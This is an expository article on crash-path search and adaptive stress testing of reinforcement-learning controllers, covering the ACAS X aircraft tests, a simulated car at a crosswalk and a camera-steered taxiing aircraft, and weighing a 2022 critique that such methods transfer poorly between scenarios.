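# Methods that search for crash paths in reinforcement-learning agents, and why they transfer poorly between scenarios

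## Testing a trained agent by searching for crashes

Crash-path search methods test decision-making software, such as the controller of a car, an aircraft or a walking robot, before it is used. The tester runs the software in simulation and looks for a sequence of events that ends in an accident. For example, a pedestrian might step out at a certain moment while the car's sensors misjudge the distance. Most of the methods date from 2015 to 2020. Several came from Stanford University and NASA's Ames Research Center, where they were first applied to a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and one came from the AI company DeepMind. In 2022, Qi Pang, Yuanyuan Yuan and Shuai Wang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology argued that such methods are hard to design and ill suited to finding many crashes, and offered their own tool.

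### The agent, the simulator and the crash

A reinforcement-learning agent makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. The standard mathematical description of this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward that scores each step with a number. For a car approaching a crosswalk, the state might be the positions and speeds of the car and a pedestrian, the action might be how hard to brake, and the reward might drop steeply if they collide. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

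A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to maximize total reward. The trained policy is the agent under test, and the tester leaves it unchanged. An episode is one run from a starting state to a crash or a time limit. A disturbance x is a random influence on the episode, such as sensor noise, wind or a pedestrian's unpredictable behavior, and p(x|s) is its probability in state s.

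The tester usually treats the simulator as a black box, running it without knowing its equations or code. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, largely had to do this because the collision avoidance system they tested was a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, require a simulator to provide only three operations. The first resets the simulation to its starting state. The second advances it one step under a disturbance the tester chooses, and returns the probability of that step and whether a crash has occurred. The third reports whether the episode is over.

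The tester also has to define a set E of failure states that count as crashes. In the aircraft tests, an episode enters E when two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, set the threshold at a head height of 0.7 metres. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call the requirement that a failure never happens a safety property. A search disproves the property if it finds a single violation. If it finds none, confidence that the property holds grows with the amount of searching, but this is not proof.

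### Why random testing is expensive

In random testing, a tester draws starting conditions at random, runs the agent and counts the crashes. Uesato and colleagues explain why this works badly for agents that seldom crash. If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, independently of the others, the chance that n episodes pass without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p.

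An agent with a failure rate of ε has a chance of e^(−1), about 37%, of completing 1/ε episodes without a failure. A tester therefore needs at least roughly 1/ε failure-free episodes to have any confidence that the rate is below ε. The chance of completing 2/ε episodes without a failure is about 14%. (Uesato and colleagues put it above 50%, but their own formula gives the lower figure.) The customary 95% confidence requires about 3/ε failure-free episodes.

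Their example is a car maker for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles, so the maker must test it over at least that distance to check, and about three times that distance for 95% confidence.

Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but random testing still needs a great many trials to find rare failures. Uesato and colleagues tested five humanoid agents, and the median one fell once in 110,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, random testing would need over 300,000 episodes, more than all of training had used. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, at the same confidence, took 510,000 episodes. Random testing also could not rank the agents. Of 50 versions saved during training, 36 had not failed once by the end of the evaluation,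 so a tester would have had no basis for choosing among them.

The 1/ε floor applies only when a tester samples without any idea of where the failures are. Crash-path search is an attempt to work out where failures are likely and test there first. A crash found this way proves that the agent can fail, but it gives no failure rate unless the tester corrects for having focused on dangerous situations, as Uesato and colleagues do by weighting each result.

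### Choosing the start or choosing every step

A tester can control only the starting state, or the disturbances at every step. Uesato and colleagues control the starting state, which is the shape of the track (described by 12 numbers) in their driving tests and the initial pose in their humanoid tests. The tester does not control or observe any later randomness in the agent or the environment.

Koren and colleagues fix the starting conditions and choose the disturbances instead. At each step, they choose six numbers per pedestrian: two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for the errors in the car's readings of position and velocity. Their crosswalk scenario takes 100 steps, so they choose 600 numbers for one pedestrian, which gives them a lot of freedom to cause a crash.

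Lee and colleagues observe that in many domains "failures can almost always be reached". For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. They learn little from the fact that a crash is possible, so they look for the most likely crash path, using p(x|s) to measure likelihood.

Whether a search finds a failure can depend on how much the tester lets it change the agent's inputs. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a neural network that steered a simulated aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. They made 400 random runs with varied positions, headings, clouds and times of day, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre line. By the arithmetic above, 400 runs without a failure rule out only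 failure rates over about 0.75%. They then let a search alter the images at every step. The search found no failure when each pixel could change by at most 2.7% of its range, but at 2.8% it drove the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps.

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021; conference version July 2022) searches for crashes by changing only the starting state. It is a fuzzer, a tester that repeatedly mutates earlier inputs and keeps the promising ones. MDPFuzz accepts only solvable starting states, from which an optimal policy would avoid a crash, so any crash is the agent's fault. It changes nothing mid-episode because an altered frame may not fit the frames around it, so the test might show the agent something that could not happen. This objection seems fair for edited frames but weaker for changes to a pedestrian's acceleration, which the simulator turns into motion by its usual physics.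 Pang and colleagues concede that changing only the starting state can miss bugs.

Crash counts from tests that begin in solvable starting states are therefore not directly comparable with counts from tests that add disturbances at every step. If the check for solvability is sound, a better agent would have avoided every crash found from a solvable start. The crashes found by adding disturbances may include many that no agent could have avoided, and the tester needs the probability of each crash path to judge how much it matters.

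### The criticism of 2022

Pang and colleagues make their case against crash-path search in one paragraph on related work. It has six targets:

- Uesato and colleagues, who train a failure predictor, a model that estimates the probability of failure from a given start, on data from weaker versions of the agent.
- Ernst, Sedwards, Zhang and Hasuo, who in 2019 published a method of falsification, the search for an input that makes a system violate a formally stated requirement.
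- Julian and colleagues, with the taxiing aircraft.
- Koren and colleagues, with the car at the crosswalk.
- Lee and colleagues, with the aircraft collision avoidance system, in the 2020 journal version of their paper.
- Yamagata and colleagues, who in 2020 applied reinforcement learning to falsification. Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had reported preliminary results under the same title.

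Pang and colleagues' most specific criticism is of the failure predictor. They object that it assumes weak and strong agents crash in similar ways, and that relying on old training data limits its ability to find new and diverse crashes. Uesato and colleagues state the assumption about weak and strong agents themselves, and accept that the method is insufficient when that assumption fails. Pang and colleagues say the other five works take "similar approaches". This description is loose, since Lee and colleagues place the falsification work close to their own method, which picks disturbances as an episode unfolds and needs no weaker agent.

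Against the five, the first complaint is that "designing the scenario-specific algorithms is hard". The targets thought otherwise. Koren and colleagues called their approach "very general" and easy to apply to other scenarios, and Julian and colleagues expected theirs to fit any existing simulator. But Koren and colleagues added a proviso, that the tester has appropriate models of the vehicle and its environment, and much of the work hides there. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, list the need for accurate models of all actors as a limitation. Their three worked examples share one template, and the tester fills it in differently each time:

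| System | What the tester sets at each step | What counts as a crash | Extra guidance for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced on a cart | A force on the cart | Pole or cart passes a set limit | Distance to the nearest failure |
| Car at a crosswalk | The pedestrian's motion and the sensor noise | Car hits pedestrian | Final distance between car and pedestrian |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Seeds for the simulator's random number generators | Two aircraft pass too close | None |

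The complaint is partly justified. It also partly applies to MDPFuzz, which defines crashes "case by case" and uses separate rules for changing the starting state in each environment. However, MDPFuzz doesn't require the tester to supply a model of p(x|s).

Pang and colleagues object that training the search takes a large amount of simulation, but they give no figures. This objection applies more to a search that learns from scratch in each scenario than to the failure predictor, which reuses data from the agent's own training.

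They also say that performance "highly depends on the data sampling method", but do not elaborate. Presumably they mean that the episodes a search happens to simulate early on affect what it finds later. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer describe a similar problem with adaptive stress testing, their name for the search for the most likely failure. They call it "susceptible to local convergence", meaning that it can settle on one crash path and miss a more likely one.

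Pang and colleagues want to find many crashes efficiently, and they object that these methods look for a path to an unsafe state instead. This is true of Lee and colleagues' search, which, once it has reached a failure, spends all its remaining effort on making the path more likely. But Lee and colleagues set out to do that, so the objection is to their goal. The objection does not apply to the failure predictor, which scores starting states and can keep proposing new ones after the first crash.

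Pang and colleagues also say that no earlier work considers the Markov property, probably meaning that nobody had used it to speed up fuzzing. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, since Lee and colleagues formulate the search itself as a Markov decision process when the simulator's state is visible.

The 2022 MDPFuzz paper did not run any of the six methods, so its case against crash-path search rests on argument alone. Its experiments ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five trained models and compared it with a version that lacked the measure of how new a sequence of states is. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) classes this as an ablation study and adds a comparison with random testing.

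### Five meanings of "generalises poorly"

Pang and colleagues write that the six works "studied a specific model/scenario" and are hard to adapt. That could mean at least five different things, and a method might do well in one sense and badly in another.

1. It fails under new starting conditions. The agent, the simulator and the task stay the same, but someone begins in a different place. Koren and colleagues moved their pedestrian's starting point back by two metres expressly to show that the search would then find different collisions.
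2. It fails on new versions of the agent. After retraining, an old crash path may be harmless and a new one may have opened up. Lee and colleagues built a variant of their method for this situation, which looks for paths that crash one system and spare a baseline.
3. It fails in new simulators. The task is the same, but the physics, the sensor models or the programming interface differ.
4. It fails on new tasks, as when a tester goes from a crosswalk to an airspace and has to write new disturbances and a new crash rule.
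5. It does not get from one failure to many different ones. Here nothing about the setting changes, and the question is whether a search that has found one crash can find others with different causes.

How well testing carries over to a new setting depends on what the tester reuses. Replaying an old crash path requires the most similarity between settings, because a slightly different braking decision early on can invalidate the rest of the path. Reusing a trained predictor requires only that danger still lies in roughly the same places. Running the whole search again requires only that someone can supply the models and the crash rule, which is the sense in which Koren and colleagues called their approach general.

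## What the search objectives can and cannot return

Pang and colleagues want a crash-path search to return many different crashes. Whether it can depends first on its objective, the quantity the search tries to maximize. Some limits would remain even if the search worked perfectly, and these can be derived algebraically before running a simulator.

### Four goals

In their 2020 survey, Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals. A path τ consists of the states and disturbances of one whole episode, and P(τ) is its probability.

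- Falsification looks for any τ that ends in E.
- Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the τ with the highest P(τ) among those that end in E.
- Failure probability estimation looks for P_fail, the sum of P(τ) over every τ that ends in E.

A fourth goal is to estimate the full distribution over failures, which gives each crash path the probability P(τ) / P_fail and every other path zero. This distribution shows what share of the agent's crashes would follow each path. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) set out to estimate it. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer call estimating it a key step in validating autonomous systems.

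The most likely failure is the peak of this distribution, and a falsifier may return any point in it. Even the full distribution does not include the failure rate. An agent that crashes once in ten episodes and one that crashes once in ten million can have the same distribution over failures, because dividing by P_fail removes the difference. Corso and colleagues show that a tester could estimate P_fail with no sampling error by drawing episodes from this distribution and weighting them correctly, but the tester would already need to know P_fail to construct the distribution exactly.

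### The objective behind adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) pursues the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different steps are independent, apart from their dependence on the current state. From a fixed starting state, the probability of a path is then a product, and the problem is to

maximize p(x₀|s₀) × p(x₁|s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1}|s_{T−1}), subject to s_T ∈ E.

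Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, so this needs two changes. The first is to take logarithms. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the path that maximizes the product also maximizes the sum of log p(x|s) over the steps. The second is to replace the condition that the path ends in E with a penalty for paths that don't. In the notation of *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, by Koren and colleagues, the reward at each step is

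- 0 on reaching a failure state,
- −α − βf(s) on reaching the time limit without a failure,
- log p(x|s) at every other step.

Here α is a large constant. The optional hint f(s) measures how far the episode ended from a failure, such as the final distance between car and pedestrian, and β sets its weight. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) still uses both terms.

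Over a whole episode, the total reward is log P(τ) for a crash path and log P(τ) − α − βf(s) for a safe path. The penalty on safe paths must therefore be larger than any advantage they have in log-likelihood. If the most likely safe path has probability 0.1 and a crash path has probability 0.0001, that advantage is log 1000, or about 6.9. With a smaller α and no hint βf(s), the safe path would have the higher reward. Koren and colleagues set α to 100,000 for the crosswalk and to infinity for the aircraft.

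The hint affects only episodes without a crash, so it cannot change which crash path scores highest. Koren and colleagues also allow a second hint, applied at every step, which can change it. Their formulation has no hint for the aircraft tests, but *Policy Validation*, a chapter of the 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making*, says the original 2015 aircraft paper used a penalty based on how narrowly the planes missed each other.

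The sign of the log-probability term differs between sources. Lee and colleagues and *Policy Validation* use the sign shown above, but Koren and colleagues and the survey print the opposite one. Taken literally, their version would reward unlikely disturbances, which contradicts their own explanations.

The crosswalk version also departs from the theory in its reward, which at each step is minus the Mahalanobis distance. For a single number, this distance is how many standard deviations the number lies from its average. For normally distributed disturbances, the log-probability falls with the square of this distance. One disturbance of four standard deviations has the same total distance as two disturbances of two, but the two smaller ones together are about 55 times as likely (e⁴). The crosswalk search therefore maximizes a quantity related to likelihood, but its best path need not be the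 most likely one.

How much of this does a tester have to rewrite for a new scenario?

| Term | New start or retrained agent | New simulator, same task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Failure states E | Keep | Restate in the new simulator's variables | Rewrite |
| Disturbance model p(x\|s) | Keep | Refit if sensors or actors behave differently | Rewrite |
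| Penalty α | Keep | Check its size | Check its size |
| Hint βf(s) | Keep | Restate | Rewrite or drop |

The disturbance model is probably the hardest of these. Lee and colleagues say a tester can build it from expert knowledge or learn it from data. When Delecki and colleagues reused the crosswalk scenario, they picked variances, such as 0.1 for errors in measured position, to represent fairly small sensor noise. That judgement affects the result, because a larger variance makes crashes caused by sensor errors more likely relative to crashes caused by the pedestrian. The complaint that these methods need scenario-specific design therefore applies to AST's inputs but not to its objective, which carries over unchanged.

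### One likely path against a hundred unlikely ones

Suppose an agent has two failure modes in one scenario. Mode A is a single path with probability 0.001. Mode B is 100 variants of a different accident, each with probability 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. B therefore causes ten times as many crashes as A.

| Goal | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Any failure | Any of the 101 paths |
| Most likely failure | A |
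| Failure probability | 0.011 |
| Distribution over failures | A 9%, B 91% (about 0.9% for each path) |

The log-probability is −6.9 for A and −9.2 for each path in B, so a perfect AST solver returns A every time. Repairing A lowers the failure probability only from 0.011 to 0.010, whereas repairing B would lower it to 0.001. The tester can still reach B by repairing A and searching again, or by redefining E to exclude crashes like A. Until then, more computing power won't find B, because the objective compares single paths, regardless of how many similar ones there are.

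The goal of falsification, by contrast, is to find any failure, so all 101 paths are equally good answers. Repeated searches from different random seeds could therefore return both modes, although the goal doesn't reward finding both. In practice, many falsifiers look for the most severe failure, using a score for how badly a path violates the requirement, which again favours a single path.

Koren and colleagues argue for searching for the most likely failure because no other failure is more likely, so its probability bounds the likelihood of failures. This bound holds for each path separately, but not for the total probability of failure. In the example, no crash path has a probability above 0.001, but the agent fails with probability 0.011. The total can exceed the bound by a factor as large as the number of crash paths, which can be enormous in a long episode.

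*Policy Validation* suggests replaying the most likely failure and trusting the agent more if that failure looks extremely implausible. I think testers should be wary of that inference for long episodes.

An agent can fail often even when each path to failure is very improbable, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin always produce some sequence, although each sequence has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. With continuous disturbances, P(τ) is a density rather than a probability, and its size depends on the units and the number of steps. A tester therefore cannot directly compare the scores of the most likely failures in two scenarios with different time steps.

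### Testing the worst start again and again

Uesato and colleagues state a similar result for searches that choose only the starting state. Let r(s₀) be the probability that the agent fails from the start s₀, taken over all the randomness the tester does not control. Repeatedly testing a start with the highest r(s₀) finds a first failure in the fewest episodes on average.

The paper omits the proof, which is short. Let m be the highest value of r(s₀). Whatever start the tester picks, the chance of failure in that episode is at most m, so the average wait for a failure is at least 1/m episodes. Repeating the worst start achieves exactly 1/m.

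Suppose the agent fails 50% of the time from one starting state and 40% of the time from another, for an unrelated reason. The fastest way to find a failure is to test only the first state, which takes two episodes on average but misses the second state, though it is nearly as dangerous. If the tester continues this way after the first failure, later failures will come from the same starting state and differ only through any remaining randomness. In a fully deterministic simulator, they would be identical.

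Always running the top choice of a perfect failure predictor would therefore give the least variety. Uesato and colleagues instead draw n starting points at random, run the one with the highest predicted risk, and draw a new set of n for the next episode. They do this mainly to guard against errors in the predictor, but it also makes the tests more varied.

With a larger n, the tester finds a failure sooner but is confined to a smaller part of the space of starts. At the standard settings, the median agent took 5 episodes to fail in driving (n = 1,000) and 33 in the humanoid task (n = 10,000). These figures fell to 3 and 11 with n ten times larger, and rose to 23 and 173 with n ten times smaller. The experiments measured speed but not how much variety the tester loses.

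The same predictor produces much broader tests when the goal is to estimate the failure rate, so the narrowness comes from the goal of finding a first failure quickly rather than from the predictor. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best strategy for estimating the rate is to sample each start in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of r(s₀). A start with a 25% risk then gets only five times as many tests as an equally common start with a 1% risk, and every start that can fail gets some.

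### Changing the starting speed

Mode A could occur at Koren and colleagues' crosswalk, where the car starts 35 metres away at 11.2 metres per second. If sensor errors keep the car from braking and the pedestrian leaves its path after 3.3 seconds, the car arrives after 3.1 seconds and hits the pedestrian. With the same disturbances but a starting speed of 10 metres per second, the car arrives after 3.5 seconds and passes behind the pedestrian.

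The replay fails, but the tester can search again from the new start without changing the objective. The search might find a version of A in which the pedestrian walks a little later. But if that version has a probability of only 0.00005, each path in B is now more likely than that version, and the search returns one of those paths instead. The small change in speed has changed which failure mode the search reports, and a tester who compared the two results might wrongly conclude that A no longer exists.

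A rule such as "stay in the car's path until it arrives" could cause a crash at both speeds. This rule is a policy that chooses disturbances based on the current state, unlike a fixed sequence. According to Corso and colleagues, optimization and path-planning methods search for whole sequences, while reinforcement learning can produce a policy. Lee and colleagues' tree search returns a sequence of random seeds, which may transfer even less well than a sequence of disturbances. The simulator uses each seed to draw from p(x|s), so the same seed can produce a different disturbance in a different state.

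Returning a fixed sequence is a limitation of the solver. From a single start, with all randomness under the tester's control, a sequence can do as well as any policy, so learning a policy has no benefit. To get a policy that works from many starts, a tester can train it on many starts without changing the reward for each episode. Corso and colleagues describe a neural network of this kind, which takes the starting state and its own previous disturbance as input.

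### Early convergence and sparse reward

Two more limits come from the solver, so a tester could remove them without a new objective. One is early convergence, which Koren and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, a solver may get stuck on a path in mode B, which is ten times less likely than mode A, if every small change to that path makes the crash less likely or prevents it. Over repeated runs, such a solver could by accident show the tester more failure modes than a perfect solver would.

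Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, measured the shortfall in a case where they knew the highest possible reward. They arranged the crosswalk so that the average disturbance at every step led to a collision, which made that reward 0. They compared a deep-learning solver, a tree search, and go-explore, which returns to promising points in earlier episodes and explores from there. With the distance hint, all three found crashes quickly, but after 100 iterations even the best solver's reward was still not near 0.

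A second stage of training then started near the end of a known crash path and moved the starting point back step by step. This brought the deep-learning solver and the tree search very close to 0, with the same reward as before.

The other limit is sparse reward. Without a hint, the solver gets no signal of whether it has succeeded until the episode ends. Rewarding likely disturbances may also lead it away from failures, since a well-built agent fails only when something unlikely happens. Koren and Kochenderfer tested this by removing the hint and starting the pedestrian 6 metres from the centre of the car's lane instead of 4. The tree search and go-explore each found a crash, but the deep-learning solver found none in 100 iterations. When they halved the time step, which doubled the episode to 100 steps, only go-explore found a crash.

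The experiment removed the hint and moved the pedestrian at the same time, so it cannot show which change made the deep-learning solver fail. But all three solvers had the same objective within each scenario, so the objective alone cannot explain why some failed. This evidence comes from one crosswalk and a limited search budget. If the result holds more widely, a better solver would also make AST easier to adapt, because the tester would no longer have to design a hint for each task.

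A new objective also needs a good solver. Methods that sample from the distribution over failures have the right target for finding both A and B, but they too can get stuck in one failure mode. Delecki and colleagues give the example of a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where a failure is any value above 5 or below −5. The two modes are equally likely, but a single run of a sampler may only ever visit one of them. Delecki and colleagues therefore start several runs from different places, 10 for a balancing pendulum and 20 for the car at the crosswalk, and they expect problems with more modes to need more runs.

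## Adaptive stress testing of aircraft and cars

Adaptive stress testing has the same objective for every system, but a tester must supply a simulator, a disturbance model and a solver. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers applied it to an aircraft collision avoidance system, a car at a crosswalk and an aircraft that steers by camera, and they found failures in all three. How much we can infer about a fourth system depends on how much of the work was specific to each one and whether anything learned in one search helped the next.

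### Searching a tree of random seeds

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced AST in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). Their solver was Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It builds a tree of partial episodes. The root is the starting state, and each branch is one choice of disturbance. The search counts the visits N(s) to each node s. For each branch a from s, it keeps a visit count N(s,a) and an estimate Q(s,a) of the total reward that will follow.

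Each iteration simulates one episode:

1. At a node already in the tree, the search adds a new random branch if the node has fewer than k·N(s)^α branches. Otherwise it follows the existing branch with the highest value of Q(s,a) + c√(log N(s) / N(s,a)). The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a situation that is not in the tree, the search adds a node for it.
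3. From there, it plays out the rest of the episode with random disturbances.
4. It uses the total reward to update Q for every branch it followed.

The rule for adding branches is called progressive widening. The possible disturbances are practically unlimited, so without this rule the search would try a new one at every visit and never learn which were good. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5, α to 0.85 and c to 100. With these settings, a node has about 320 branches after 2,000 visits, an average of about six visits per branch.

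Tree search repeatedly returns to earlier situations, but it could not save or restore the collision avoidance program's hidden state. Lee and colleagues therefore let the search choose only the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same list of seeds always produces the same episode, so the search can identify each node by its seeds and return to it by resetting the simulator and replaying them.

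The 2015 version of the search chose the best seed for the first step, fixed that choice, and started again from the second step. The algorithm in the 2020 article by Lee and colleagues runs as one continuous loop and stores the best complete episode, which probably ends in a random playout.

Controlling only the seed makes the search easier to connect to a new simulator, but also cruder. Neighbouring seeds give unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot slightly adjust a promising one. It can only draw more at random and keep the best. One seed also sets every random quantity in a step, so the search can't keep a useful movement and discard the sensor noise that came with it.

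### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, the planned replacement for TCAS, the collision-warning system used on airliners. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. Lee and colleagues were part of the team validating ACAS X and got the prototypes from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

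The simulated sensors had no noise, and the simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled the rest of the pilots' flying, including turns, climbs and changes of speed. The probabilities of these manoeuvres came from a model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar records of the whole US airspace. Few other fields have a ready-made disturbance model of this quality.

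For encounters between two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting situations that were likely to lead to trouble and ran 2,000 iterations on each. The search found a near-collision in 18. In the other 82, they could not tell whether the search had missed a failure or none was possible. They sorted the failures by hand into four main kinds:

- The aircraft cross in altitude while a pilot is still reacting, so the instruction sends them back towards each other.
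- One aircraft turns or changes altitude unusually fast.
- A pilot manoeuvres hard against the instruction before obeying it.
- One aircraft suddenly accelerates towards the other as they are about to pass.

Most failures had several causes. Lee and colleagues judged some types of failure very unlikely in practice. They judged the last type even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive.

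With three aircraft, the search ran 1,000 iterations from each of 100 starting situations and found near-collisions in 25 of them. The most important failure was a deadlock. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so each of the three could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and closed in on each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. In another new kind of failure, one aircraft had too little room between a second above it and a third below.

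Three of the four failure modes from the two-aircraft tests appeared again. Lee and colleagues attribute the absence of the fast-turn mode to the starting layout, in which the aircraft formed a circle and all headed for the centre. The failure modes found therefore depended on how the testers placed the aircraft as well as on ACAS X.

Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with random testing on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time. Random testing found no near-collisions at any time limit, up to about 2,500 seconds per encounter, while tree search found more as the limit rose. But tree search was guided by the closest distance between the two aircraft. Without that guidance, it would have searched largely at random until it found a failure.

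### Failures that the older system avoids

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS also wants to know where the new system does worse. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues searched for such cases in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) by running two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. The reward rises if the ACAS X aircraft come close to each other and falls if the TCAS aircraft do, and it includes the log-probabilities of both paths. The two copies together act as one larger simulator that takes a seed, so the tree search needed no changes.

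The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because once the two systems give different advice, the same seed can produce different manoeuvres in the two copies. Some of the difference in outcome may therefore come from how the pilots flew.

The testers added a penalty for paths in which a pilot accelerates hard against an instruction, because the ACAS X team already knew about that failure and wanted to see others. They also kept the ten best paths from each search instead of one. They searched from 2,700 starting situations. Each search took three processor-hours, for a total of about 11 months on a single processor. Of the 27,000 paths, 28 led to a near-collision when the aircraft used ACAS X but not when they used TCAS. These came from only 10 starting situations, and the testers judged all of them rare in practice. In one example, both aircraft were changing altitude at over 70 feet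 per second. ACAS X was too late in instructing them to level off. With TCAS, which gave no instruction, the aircraft passed safely.

The 2020 article by Lee and colleagues also reports the reverse experiment, a search for failures of TCAS that ACAS X avoids. It found 39 near-collisions from 22 starting situations. In one, TCAS told the aircraft to cross in altitude and then reversed the instruction shortly before they crossed. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures than ACAS X.

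Starting situations are probably better to count than paths, since paths from the same start may be nearly identical. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about 5% of the time. In much larger random simulations, which give stronger evidence in the same direction, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS. The AST results became part of the certification case for ACAS X, which RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted in September 2018.

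Replacing ACAS X with TCAS was about as easy as a transfer can be. The two programs had the same inputs and outputs, so the testers kept the simulator and every search setting, but they still started each search with an empty tree.

### A car at a crosswalk

Koren and colleagues moved AST from aircraft to cars in 2018. Their driving software was a standard car-following model, adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. It ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. They knew this was unsafe, and wanted to show that AST could exploit a weakness, not to test good driving software.

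They compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose disturbances. The network takes in each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which the solver draws the next disturbance. After each batch of simulated episodes, the solver updates the network by a limited amount to make disturbances that did better than expected more likely. Unlike tree search with seeds, deep reinforcement learning can adjust each part of a disturbance separately.

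Both solvers received a penalty of 10,000 for an episode without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end of the episode. The table gives the results for three starting set-ups. A reward closer to zero is better. A call is one step of the simulator.

| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward with noise removed | Deep learning: reward | Tree search: calls per run | Deep learning: calls |
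|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | −131 | −71 | −62 | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | −38 | −15 | −1.7 | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two, on opposite sides | −161 | −104 | −52 | 16.1 million | 1 million |

Deep learning found the higher-scoring path each time, even after Koren and colleagues recalculated the tree search's reward without its sensor noise. They describe deep learning's path as more likely, but the size of the reward gap is misleading. In the 2018 experiments, the reward at each step was −log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's Mahalanobis distance. A hundred disturbances of a tenth of a standard deviation each lower the total reward by 9.5 but the true log-likelihood by only 0.5. The formula therefore heavily penalizes the small leftover noise that tree search had trouble removing.

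The claim about the number of calls is weaker. Koren and colleagues say deep learning needed less than 1% as many calls as tree search, but they multiplied the average tree-search run by 100 to represent the runs needed for confidence in the result. Even then, the claim fails for the second set-up, where the figure is 43%. Without the multiplication, tree search found a collision there with about a fortieth of the calls deep learning used. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because tree search's count stops at the first collision, while deep learning's covers the whole search for a good path. Deep learning probably needed fewer calls in the two harder set-ups, but the experiment doesn't show how many fewer.

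In the first and third set-ups, the pedestrian walked into the car's path and was to blame, so the designer had nothing to fix. In the second, the pedestrian kept walking and the car reacted too late because it had ignored anyone still on the kerb. Moving one pedestrian by two metres therefore changed whether the search found a real design flaw. Koren and colleagues suggest narrowing E to collisions that are the car's fault, but a tester would then have to write a formal model of blame for each kind of traffic.

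### Steering by camera

In 2020, Julian and colleagues tested a taxiing aircraft, which posed a different problem because the disturbance was an altered image. A neural network steered a simulated Cessna at 5 metres per second, using one picture per second from a wing camera. The aircraft failed if it strayed more than 10 metres from the centre line. Even after the testers shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, the search would have had to set 128 numbers at every step.

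At each step, the search chose only which way to push the rudder and how much any pixel in the controller's input image could change. Marabou, a program for proving properties of neural networks, then calculated the image change within that limit that would push the rudder furthest that way. Marabou needs the network's internal weights, so only the flight simulator remained a black box. When the testers replaced Marabou with the best of 5,000 random image changes, which took about as long, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres, so the search depended on a component made for one kind of controller.

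Julian and colleagues also compared tree search with deep learning, here a network that estimates Q for all states at once. With pixel changes of up to 3.5%, both solvers drove the aircraft off the taxiway:

| Options at each step | Tree search: steps to failure | Tree search: log-likelihood | Deep learning: steps to failure | Deep learning: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | −148 | 28 | −197 |
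| 4 | 35 | −214 | 39 | −253 |
| 6 | 46 | −250 | 27 | −167 |

Tree search did better with few options and deep learning with six. Neither was close to the best answer in the last row. The six options included the original two, so the 21-step path with a score of −148 was still available, but tree search returned a path that scored 102 points lower. The extra options made tree search worse, so a tester adapting AST must also choose a suitable set of options.

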